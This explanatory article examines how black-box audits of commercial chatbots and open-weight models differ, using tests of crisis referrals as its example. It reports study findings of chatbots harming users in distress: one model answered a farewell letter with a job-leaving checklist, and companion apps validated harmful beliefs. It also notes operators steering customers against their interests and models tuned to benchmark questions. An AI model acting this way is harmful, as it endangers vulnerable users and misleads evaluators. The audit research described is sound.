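# Auditing commercial chatbots alongside open research models: what black-box testing can and cannot establish

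## What a black-box audit of a chatbot is

A black-box audit of a chatbot is a structured test by someone who can only send the chatbot messages and read its replies. The auditor writes a set of messages, sends them, records the replies and scores them against a stated standard. Most outside testing of commercial chatbots takes this form, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models on their own servers. Other developers publish models for anyone to download, and researchers often test both sorts side by side with the same messages and scoring. Much of the difficulty in comparing the results comes from testing two different kinds of object in the same way.

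Suppose a small research group wants to know whether chatbots tell a user in distress where to get help. It picks two commercial chatbots and two downloadable models. One of its test messages is "I've stopped seeing the point of any of it."

### One message through a commercial chatbot

When a tester types a message into a chatbot's website, the reply comes from a deployed system, which combines one or more models with hidden instructions, filters, tools, memory and routing. A model is only the trained network that produces text.

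Each message comes with information about the user's account, such as the subscription and any experiment the company has placed the user in, and software may use this information to choose a model. On ChatGPT, the available models depend on the user's plan, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna is becoming the default on the Free and Go plans. In March 2026 OpenAI also made a smaller model the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a long test session could end on a different model from the one it began with. The content of the message can also affect the choice. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), whichever model the user had picked. The Decoder, a technology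 news site, reported that the switch worked message by message and was obvious only to users who asked about it. This complicates an audit of how a chatbot responds to distress, because the messages being tested are the ones most likely to change which model answers.

The software inserts a system prompt before the conversation begins. The company writes this text, and the user normally does not see it. Anthropic's prompt for its Claude apps includes guidance on sensitive conversations. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. A shop or clinic that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can also write a system prompt, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026)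 examines operators who use theirs to steer customers against the customers' own interests.

The service may also add the user's history to the text at this point, including saved preferences, memories and earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if the risk looks serious. A new test account has no such history, so the group's message would lack the context that a real user in trouble might have built up over weeks.

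Then the model produces the reply by computing a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Because of the random draw, the same message can produce a referral one time and not the next. The model may also call a tool, such as web search, and use the results in its answer.

Filters can act on both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and trigger a banner with sources of help. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes this banner to "a separate detection system" and says that the helplines depend on the user's location and that the banner does not reappear for about two hours after the user has seen it. A tester who copies only the text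 of the reply would therefore record a failure where a real user saw a phone number. A tester who sends forty distress messages in an hour from one account might see the banner once and count the other thirty-nine replies as failures.

In *Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 workshop paper, Neumann and Singh use the term "middle layers" for everything between the user's message, the model and the final reply. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The memory layer adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the therapeutic guidelines respond to the work theme, and the safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. They concede that the escalation may well be right. But a test of the model alone would miss it, and a test of the final reply would not show which layer had caused it.

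### The same message on the auditor's own machine

The group now downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computer. It needs no account, and no router chooses between models. The group can write the system prompt or leave it out. It sets how random the model's word choices are, and it can fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, so that the same message gets the same reply as long as the hardware and software stay the same. It can also keep the model file and repeat the test years later.

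| Stage | Commercial chatbot, on its website | Open-weight model, on the auditor's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account and routing | The company chooses; the auditor sees at most a model name | None; the auditor loads one particular file |
| Hidden instructions | The company writes them and may publish some | The auditor writes them or omits them |
| Memory and history | The auditor can switch off the visible features | Only what the auditor supplies |
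| Model | Exact version out of sight | Fixed, and open to inspection |
| Random draw | The company's settings | The auditor's settings and seed |
| Tools | The auditor can switch off some | None unless the auditor adds them |
| Filters and display | Effects sometimes visible, workings hidden | None unless the auditor adds them |

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path of a message more finely, into nine layers, and record how far an outsider can control each. In their tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they could send identical text, use fresh browsers and turn off visible personalisation. They could only approximate the hidden instructions, and they could not control the machinery that serves the model or the exact version of its weights (the numbers set by training).

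An auditor who runs a model must make choices that a company otherwise makes in private, and must report them. One is quantization, compressing the model's weights to fit on a smaller machine, which can change its replies. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, reports the quantization of its self-hosted model and releases all its prompts. According to the paper, a large share of language-model research at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, releases no prompts.

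The group is about to compare a bare model, running on its own machine, with a finished product. Suppose the open-weight model names a source of help in 85 of its replies to 100 distress messages. The commercial chatbot does so in the text of 80 replies, and a banner appears beside 15 of the other 20. The open model leads by five points if the group scores only the text, but the commercial product leads by ten, 95 to 85, if the group scores everything the user sees. Both counts are correct, but the group can't tell from either which developer trained its model better, because the commercial model's 80 also reflects a system prompt that the open model never had.

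### Access and openness

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The group sends its distress messages and counts the replies that name a helpline. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next words. The group might then learn that "helpline" had a probability of 0.45 where the model picked another word, so whether the reply included the referral was close to a coin toss.

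White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. The group could retrain it on a few hundred ordinary customer-service chats, as a business might, and check whether it still makes the referrals. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the system was built and how people use it, such as training data, code and the company's internal test results. With this access, the group could find out whether the company's staff had already seen referrals become less common late in long conversations.

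White-box access does not include outside-the-box access. A person can hold every weight of a model and know next to nothing about the text that shaped it, which is the usual position of someone who downloads one. Hence three degrees of openness:

- A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so that others can reach it only through the provider. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed.
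- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its training data may still be secret. Meta's Llama 3.1 is an example.
- A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, usually for research. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models in this way.

A model's openness often doesn't match the access a particular auditor has to it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a real study similar to the invented audit, ran 810 conversations between simulated users with mental-health vulnerabilities and nine models (30 user profiles, each run three times with each model). One of the nine was the open-weight model Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion weights. The researchers reached all nine through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models by API, the programming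 interface through which software sends requests to a model. They therefore tested an open-weight model much as if it were closed, and tested the Claude models without the Claude.ai website and its banner. This put the models on a more equal footing, but it meant that the study tested none of the consumer products.

Publishing a model's weights also does not reveal the software around it. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a company can add its own filters and prompts to an open model, and that the resulting application may be as opaque to outsiders as any other. Conversely, a developer can give selected testers closer access to a closed model under contract.

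### Audits, benchmarks and auditors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, usually used to rank models. An audit tests whether a particular system meets a given standard. The same items can serve both purposes. A score of 91% on a set of distress messages becomes an audit finding once the auditor states which system was tested, under what settings, and what score counts as good enough.

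People disagree about how much access the word "audit" implies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve their term for outside scrutiny based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, a research group with only black-box access is doing a weaker kind of assessment. Casper and colleagues use the word more broadly, for structured evaluations that identify risks by checking models and methods against specific requirements. Black-box tests fit this broader usage, which does little harm as long as the auditor states what access the test had.

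The broader usage is also older. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords, and later researchers sent employers matched CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the method on internet platforms. They noted that an audit of Google's search engine would examine one particular company, whereas housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, without focusing on any one of them. Two of their five designs resemble what chatbot auditors now do. In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform repeated queries, perhaps through its API. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, as when the research group opens an account for an invented person in distress. The other three designs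 were reading the platform's code, collecting information from ordinary users, and recruiting people to act as testers. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would settle much, because nobody can tell what a complicated algorithm will do without feeding it data. This is even more true of a language model, because its billions of weights, unlike code, aren't written for people to read.

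Academics carry out many of these audits, but journalists, non-profits and government bodies do too. Sandvig and colleagues cite a journalist at *The Atlantic* who queried Netflix's web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, tested Claude with accounts that posed as users aged 13 to 17. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed problems those tests found. Regulators also inspect online platforms, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, has reviewed the technical methods they could use.

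### Coverage and external validity

Coverage is the range of systems, prompts, users, languages and dates that an audit includes. The number of tests needed grows quickly as coverage widens. Common Sense Media looked at Claude's default mode and its Health mode, in the app and on the website, with free and paid accounts, with web search on and off, and with memory on and off. Testing every combination of those five settings would require 32 configurations of a single product, not counting variations in the prompts.

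External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Suppose the research group sends one commercial chatbot 100 messages in English, each in a new chat, from a free account during one week in March, and counts 96 referrals. That count can be accurate without showing whether the chatbot would behave similarly for a Spanish speaker, thirty messages into a conversation, or in June. Testing more conditions helps because it replaces some of these guesses with measurements, but it does not guarantee external validity. A thousand messages on every kind of trouble, all written in researchers' tidy sentences, may still be a poor guide to what people type late at night. The setting matters too, and Wang and colleagues use the term "context validity" for the narrower question of whether a result from one testing environment carries over to another.

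Anthropic's own figures from late 2025 show how much a chatbot's results can differ between tests. On single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7%. In conversations of several turns, the figures were 86% for Opus and 78% for Sonnet. The two tests used different scenarios and checked different behaviours, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of a longer conversation. But judged on the single-message results alone, the two models would have seemed equally good and close to perfect. Anthropic also ran these tests without the system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model itself, so none of the four figures measures how often Claude.ai responds appropriately to its users.

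## Deciding what the audit is meant to show

The research group's commercial chatbot makes 95 referrals if the banner counts as a referral and 80 if it doesn't, while the open-weight model makes 85. If the group decides how to count after seeing these results, it can choose which system comes out ahead. It should therefore write down its claim before it chooses systems or prompts.

Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also begins with objectives. NIST invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends also setting the standard of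 evidence before testing, where feasible, because no single accuracy threshold suits every claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends pre-registration, which means lodging a dated plan before the tests begin. Readers could then at least see whether the group had switched its threshold between 80 and 95.

### Five claims from one set of messages

The group's first plan covers two commercial chatbots, A and B, which it uses on their websites, and two open-weight models, C and D, which it runs on its own machine without a system prompt. It will send each of them the same 100 English messages from people in distress, every message in a new chat, during one week in March. It counts a referral when the user sees a named source of help, in the reply or beside it. From this plan the group might hope to make any of five claims:

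- Chatbot A can leave a distressed user without a referral.
- Chatbot A gives a referral 95% of the time.
- Chatbot A gives referrals more often than Model C.
- Chatbot A gives more referrals because its developer trained it more carefully.
- Chatbot A never leaves a distressed user without a referral.

All five depend on what counts as a referral. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The choice of definition can change a result substantially. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had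 specified, such as a particular crisis service. But of the conversations with a missed step, only 18% ended with a reply that offered no route to human help, and 5.5% offered none at any point. The failure rate after full recognition is therefore about 35%, 6% or 2%, depending on the definition.

One clear transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. For *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent about 2,000 messages from public datasets to five models. In one message, the user had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job, including an exit interview. That reply proves that the model can miss a likely suicide message.

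A claim about how often something happens needs a denominator. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues rated 2.79% of Grok 4 Fast's replies as harmful, but about 60% of their test messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the figure was 17.5%. A reader who sees only the lower rate will badly underestimate the risk to someone who self-harms.

A comparison also requires the measurement to mean the same thing for both systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, copying only the reply text from every system undercounts help from any product that displays some of it in a banner.

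Explaining a difference is harder still, because the group would have to change one possible cause while holding the others fixed, or look inside the systems.

The last claim, that something never happens, is the hardest to support because a single counterexample refutes it. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real ones. Only six involved a user at risk, and none of those users had gone without crisis resources. A separate screening of all 20,000 found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had offered no crisis resources.

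### What closed and open-weight models can support

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out which research goals each type of model can serve. They use "closed model" to mean the whole hidden system behind an interface, such as ChatGPT in a browser. They focus on research whose conclusions generalise at least a little, even if only to the next run of the same model on similar data.

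An audit can have three main goals. Model evaluation tests what a model does with a given input, and model comparison does the same for two or more models. Model interpretability is the search for the mechanisms behind the behaviour, using either outputs (behavioural) or internal activity (mechanistic). Two less demanding goals are existence proofs and generating candidate solutions that someone can verify by other means, such as a mathematical proof.

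| Goal | Is a closed model sufficient? | Is an open-weight model sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes |
| Generating verifiable solutions | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Only in principle, after mitigating the versioning problem | Yes |
| Model comparison | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Interpretability, behavioural | Only in principle, after mitigating versioning, credit assignment and information restriction | Yes |
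| Interpretability, mechanistic | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The framework covers four of the group's five claims. The first is an existence proof, the second is an evaluation, the third is a comparison, and the claim about careful training falls under interpretability. The framework has no row for the remaining claim, that a behaviour never occurs.

Auditors who draw conclusions about a chatbot usually assume that next month's system of the same name will resemble the one they tested. Michaelov and colleagues point out that ChatGPT changes regularly, and that OpenAI has not always announced the changes or released them to every user at once. A provider can also retire a model, after which nobody can repeat the test. Providers could let users select an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give trustworthy assurances about both,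 but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. An auditor can still check for drift, and should report dates and version names. Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) could do little more than this in *clembench*, which compared closed and open models at word games, and they described the programming interface as "a black box on top of a black box".

Open weights largely solve this problem, because the auditor holds a fixed file. The auditor should still record the source and date of the download and the hardware and software used, and keep a copy if the licence allows, since the developer may replace or withdraw the file.

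An outsider can't reliably attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model inside it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. The system prompt, filters, web search and method of choosing words may all contribute. For example, a model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, and a tester who sees only the answers could mistake the calculator's work for the model's. Providers could help by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting researchers configure the surrounding parts. Open weights let researchers run the model by itself, but they would need open versions of a product's other parts to assign credit among those.

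A closed system typically returns only text, which is not enough to answer some questions. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. With open weights, a researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves", which is odd but possible, a higher probability than "water", which would be useless. With a closed system, the researcher could ask which word makes more sense, but that tests the ability to answer questions about sentences, which tends to be better in larger and more heavily tuned models. A comparison of open and closed models could therefore overstate how well the commercial ones do. Providers could solve part of the problem by reporting probabilities for words that the user chooses, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has done so since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model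 from AI21.

Open weights give an auditor access to all of a model's output probabilities and its internal activity, but not to its training data. This matters for an audit like that of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, which took its test messages from publicly downloadable datasets. A model may have seen some of those messages in training, and having its weights would not settle whether it had. Open weights also don't make the test messages realistic or the scoring valid.

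### When the product is the right thing to test

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, give psychologists similar advice. This makes sense when any capable model would do for the experiment, but someone who wants to know what ChatGPT tells its users can't find out by testing Llama. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of proprietary models include at least one open model, which others can then test again. This compromise suits a mixed audit better.

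Michaelov and colleagues do allow for studies of products. They say that research into the effects of AI on people should generally use the systems people actually have, and should justify that choice explicitly. But their framework is unclear about what this permits. In their table, evaluating a closed model requires only a remedy for versioning, but they also say that the credit assignment problem threatens evaluation.

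The conflict disappears once the auditor says what the claim is about. If the claim is about the trained network inside Chatbot A, credit assignment is a problem even for a simple referral rate, because the system prompt and filters may have affected every reply. If it is about Chatbot A as people use it, the prompt and filters are part of what is being measured. The same applies to comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete products, as long as they drew no conclusions about why one did better.

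*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products through their public interfaces, using 960 conversations of 20 turns each with simulated users in suicidal crisis. It measured the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or standing in for professional care. The share was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.7% for the companion app Replika and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. On Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, it was between 85.0% and 92.5%, depending on the character. A parent or regulator can use these figures without knowing anything about the models' weights.

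Liao and colleagues say that they cannot determine from their data whether the failures came from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. They also call the results a snapshot, taken between May and July 2026. A dated rate is more informative than an existence proof, but it doesn't predict how the products will behave later. The framework has no obvious place for such a rate, although a regulator investigating those months may want exactly this. If a product changed in June, however, its rate averages the results of two different versions.

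The same study suggests that outside testers can sometimes identify which part of a chatbot product causes a behavior. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters on the same default model: a therapist, a best friend and a "bully cheerleader". If everything else behind the three was the same, any difference beyond chance came from the character. None of the three brought the rate close to Claude's. This method only works for the parts that users can change.

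A sound result about one system can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. In one of their tests, Stamatis and colleagues found potentially harmful content in 0.4% of Ash's replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% to 44% for three GPT-5 models. They warn that these comparisons reflect how models behave through an API and don't isolate what a product's own safeguards add. So the figures can't show that Ash is safer than ChatGPT, because the test left out ChatGPT's safeguards.

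Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues are less careful here. They use "LLM" and "chatbot" interchangeably, and say in a footnote that the distinction is irrelevant to their research. They then conclude from their findings that alignment and safety engineering play a central role, "beyond model scale or openness". Their evidence can't separate these causes, because it consists of replies from five models that differ in size, developer, training data and openness all at once.

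The results also don't separate open models from closed ones. The harmful share was 0.51% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.80% for Llama 4 Scout, both open-weight, while the closed models ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These rates are still useful as measurements of those systems on those messages. To test whether a particular safety step explains a difference in rates, researchers could train two copies of one open-weight model, omit the step from one, and send both the same messages.

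### Writing the claim down

With its invented results in hand, the group could defend a statement like this:

> We tested Chatbot A on new free accounts from 2 to 8 March. Counting banners, it showed a named source of help for 95 of our 100 English test messages. Model C, which we ran without a system prompt or filters, named one for 85 of the same messages.

A press release might turn this into something much larger:

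> Chatbot A is better aligned than open models because its developer takes safety more seriously, and people in crisis can rely on it.

"Better aligned" is a claim about the trained network, but on text alone Chatbot A scored lower than Model C, 80 to 85. "Open models" refers to a whole class, of which the group tested only two. "Because" implies a cause that the group didn't test. "Can rely on it" is a claim about real people at any time, based on messages researchers sent during one week. The five messages that got no referral are also evidence against that claim.

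Michaelov and colleagues supply a checklist that would catch most of this. It has three questions:

1. Do any main claims depend on a model's behaviour generalising? For a bare existence proof the answer is no, and the other two questions fall away.
2. Is each system clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for others to check? For a chat interface or API the answer is generally no, so the researchers need a strong justification, such as the product's wide use.
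3. Is there enough information about the model to support the claim? Text may suffice for ranking models on one dataset, whereas an explanation of their behaviour requires details of their design and training data.

According to the notes to the third question, it is generally inappropriate to compare a closed product that can search the internet with a language model in isolation. The group's plan to compare Chatbot A with Model C may do that. The group can still report the difference between what A's users see and what a business gets when it downloads C and adds nothing. To find out whose model is better, it needs a different test, with the same system prompt for all four systems and web search off. Even then, it would have to test A and B through an API whose inner workings it can't see.

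## Choosing the commercial and research systems to compare

The research group hasn't yet explained in its plan why it chose these four systems. If Chatbots A and B do better than Models C and D, readers may assume this is because A and B are commercial, when the real reason could be their size, age, purpose or country of origin.

### An early mixed comparison

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo*, ran into this problem when they studied how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment by users. They had 360,000 conversations between customers and a chatbot that their university team had built for a competition, and they estimated that about 4% included sexually explicit messages. From a random sample of those messages they wrote 35 prompts, ranging from questions about the system's gender to insults and demands for sex. They sent the prompts to five kinds of system:

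- commercial assistants: Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Home and Microsoft's Cortana;
- rule-based bots, which pick replies by hand-written rules: Eliza, Parry, Alice and Alley;
- data-driven systems, which learn or retrieve replies from recorded conversations: Cleverbot, NeuralConvo and a retrieval program;
- a small in-house model, which learned from 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages after a filter had removed profanity;
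- adult-only bots, whose makers designed them to encourage sexual talk, as an example of what other systems should avoid. (The paper counts six of these but names five.)

Two annotators sorted the 689 replies into 14 categories. Their agreement was 0.66 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The commercial assistants mostly avoided the subject by showing search results, giving no answer or saying they didn't know. Siri was an exception and usually told the user off for an insult. The rule-based bots varied more and often deflected, as Eliza did by turning the question back on the user. The data-driven systems mostly produced ungrammatical or irrelevant replies, though some read as flirting and others as insults in return. The adult-only bots mainly flirted and also insulted users more than any other group.

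These are useful descriptions of particular systems in 2018, but they don't show how being commercial affected the results. The four commercial assistants were all voice products from very large companies, and the other groups contained nothing similar. Cleverbot might have helped to separate the effect of ownership from that of method, because it is a closed, data-driven product that the researchers used through its website. However, they grouped it by method with two research systems.

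A follow-up, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), gives scores for each system. In the study, 472 crowd workers rated how appropriate 2,441 replies to 109 prompts were. On a scale from 0 to 1, Cleverbot scored 0.414, which put it in the same statistical cluster as Alexa (0.426) and Siri (0.431). The cluster also included NeuralConvo and Eliza, a program from the 1960s, so it did not separate systems by commercial status. Alley, a rule-based bot for people learning English, scored highest. It politely refused 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Cortana and 2% for Alexa, and raters liked polite refusal best.

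Safe conduct was also hard to tell from incoherence in the 2018 study. When a user asked one system what it was wearing, it replied "I'm here". This is neither flirtation nor an objection, and it probably reflects no policy. Cercas Curry and Rieser classed such replies as "nonsensical", along with search results and "I don't know". Most replies from both the commercial and the data-driven systems therefore fell into a single category, which mixed evasion that a company may have chosen with broken sentences that were simply failures. The follow-up excluded incoherent replies from its ratings, so a system that usually produced nonsense was rated only on its other replies. A later section covers how to score such replies, but an auditor can avoid much of the problem by choosing a comparator that can hold a conversation.

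### What one filtered model could show

Some researchers had suggested that data-driven chatbots behave badly because they learn bias from their training conversations. Cercas Curry and Rieser's in-house model had learned from "clean" data, yet annotators still read some of its replies as flirtatious. In their abstract, they take this to suggest that inappropriate behaviour "is not caused by data bias".

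The experiment can't support that, because it didn't include an otherwise identical version of the in-house model trained on the unfiltered messages. In the follow-up, 44% of the in-house model's replies were flirtatious. If the unfiltered version's rate had been 80%, filtering would have cut the rate nearly in half, and biased data would be a large part of the explanation. If its rate had also been 44%, filtering would have made no difference.

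The filter was also narrow. It used a list of swear words and a search for messages similar to known problem queries, but flirting seldom requires swearing. Asked about its body, the model replied, "How about you ask me?", and every word of that could pass a profanity filter. Cercas Curry and Rieser explain that people read meaning into such replies from the context, which may well be right for a model that often makes little sense. But people could do the same with an unfiltered model's replies, so this explanation doesn't rule out an effect of the data. The in-house model's replies do show that removing profanity from the training data was not enough to prevent replies that people took as flirting.

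### Open models in late 2026

Auditors now have far better open systems to choose from as comparators. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, divides these systems into two groups. The open-weight models come mostly from companies and include Meta's Llama and Muse, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. The fully open models include OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because NVIDIA releases much, but not all, of their training data.

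The choice between these groups depends on the claim. A commercial open-weight model is the natural comparison for claims about what a business could use instead of a closed model. A fully open model is better for tracing a behaviour to its source. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduces a family of models that researchers can trace back to their training data. The auditors could search that data for their own test messages, or for examples of people receiving a crisis line's number.

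Some fully open models are not chatbots. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announces five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters (weights), all of them base models. A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer as an assistant. Given "I've stopped seeing the point of any of it", it might continue writing as the person who sent the message. Counting that as a missed referral would repeat the confusion of 2018.

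Even the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on an index that combines many capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

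Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If the group writes new test messages, its audit will resemble a private benchmark, and the larger gap may be the better guide. The gap is probably larger still for fully open models such as Olmo, whose newest version in Lambert's list of October 2026 dates from November 2025.

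These gaps matter because a weaker model may fail to give a referral only because it hasn't recognised the distress. Model C gave no referral in 15 of its 100 replies. To check whether this was the reason, the group could send those 15 messages again in new chats and ask whether the writer might be at risk. If Model C answers yes for nine of them, it could recognise the danger in those nine when asked and still gave no referral, but it may not have understood the six for which it answers no. The check is imperfect because the question gives a strong hint, but without it the group might blame all 15 failures on poor safety training.

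The group could also match systems by capability. Raschka's method already pairs Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic still offers that older Claude model, comparing those two would be less lopsided than comparing Kimi with the newest Claude. Systems with similar general ability may still differ in how well they notice despair, so the check on missed referrals would still be worth doing.

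### Three fair comparisons

"Fair" can mean several things here, depending on which question the group wants to answer. Three designs each hold something important constant:

| Design | First system | Second system | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product against product | Chatbot A on its website | Model C with a system prompt, a filter and a helpline banner | Which finished service shows people help more often? |
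| Bare endpoint against bare endpoint | Chatbot A's model through its API | Model C with the same system prompt and no filter | Which model does so with little around it? |
| One model, two hosts | Model C through its developer's service | Model C on the group's machine | What does the developer's service change? |

The group's first plan compared a finished product with a bare model. To compare one product with another, the group must turn Model C into something like a product. It could write a system prompt that tells the model to name a crisis service whenever a user may be at risk, and then add a filter. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a small classifier that can apply a safety policy written by whoever installs it. The code in *Qwen3Guard Gen 0.6B GGUF*, a repackaged copy of another filter called Qwen3Guard, shows that the filter has a category for suicide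 and self-harm. Whenever the filter put a message in that category, the group's software could display a banner with a helpline, much as Claude.ai does.

The drawback is that the group would then be auditing its own work. It knows the 100 test messages and could adjust the prompt and filter until every one got a referral. It should therefore use other messages to adjust them, and leave both alone once the test begins. It should also report the count at each stage, for example 85 referrals from the bare model, 92 with the system prompt and 98 with the banner. These counts would show what a fairly careful business could get from Model C, but not what businesses using it actually offer.

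A commercial product built on an open-weight model avoids this problem, and several developers run one, but they may add filters that outsiders can't see. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five chat services, including those of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, with 80 politically sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers and found blocking that was separate from the models. This blocking could act on the user's message, the web search or the reply. Sometimes a service generated part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message.

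One design compares models through their bare endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. The group gives every model the same system prompt, turns off search and memory, and adds no filters, though a closed model's provider may still apply its own. A later section covers how far API results carry over to the website.

In the largest recent example, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) examine when models refuse or dodge sensitive requests. They collected 1,118 statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other risky topics, and sent a selection of them to 15 models in 13 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately). They ran seven open-weight models only on their own servers, reached seven closed ones through the providers' APIs, and tested DeepSeek V3 both ways. They used VPNs to make the API requests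 appear to come from 12 countries. They gave every model the same short instruction, kept its default settings, and collected over 700,000 replies in total.

The study distinguishes hard moderation (outright refusal) from soft moderation (evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and even falsehoods). It counts a referral to a mental-health helpline as soft moderation, so it would class the behaviour the research group hopes to see as a restriction. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate, 38.4%, and GPT-4.1 the lowest, 20.6%. Both models are closed, so a reader could have inferred little about a model's moderation rate from knowing that it was closed.

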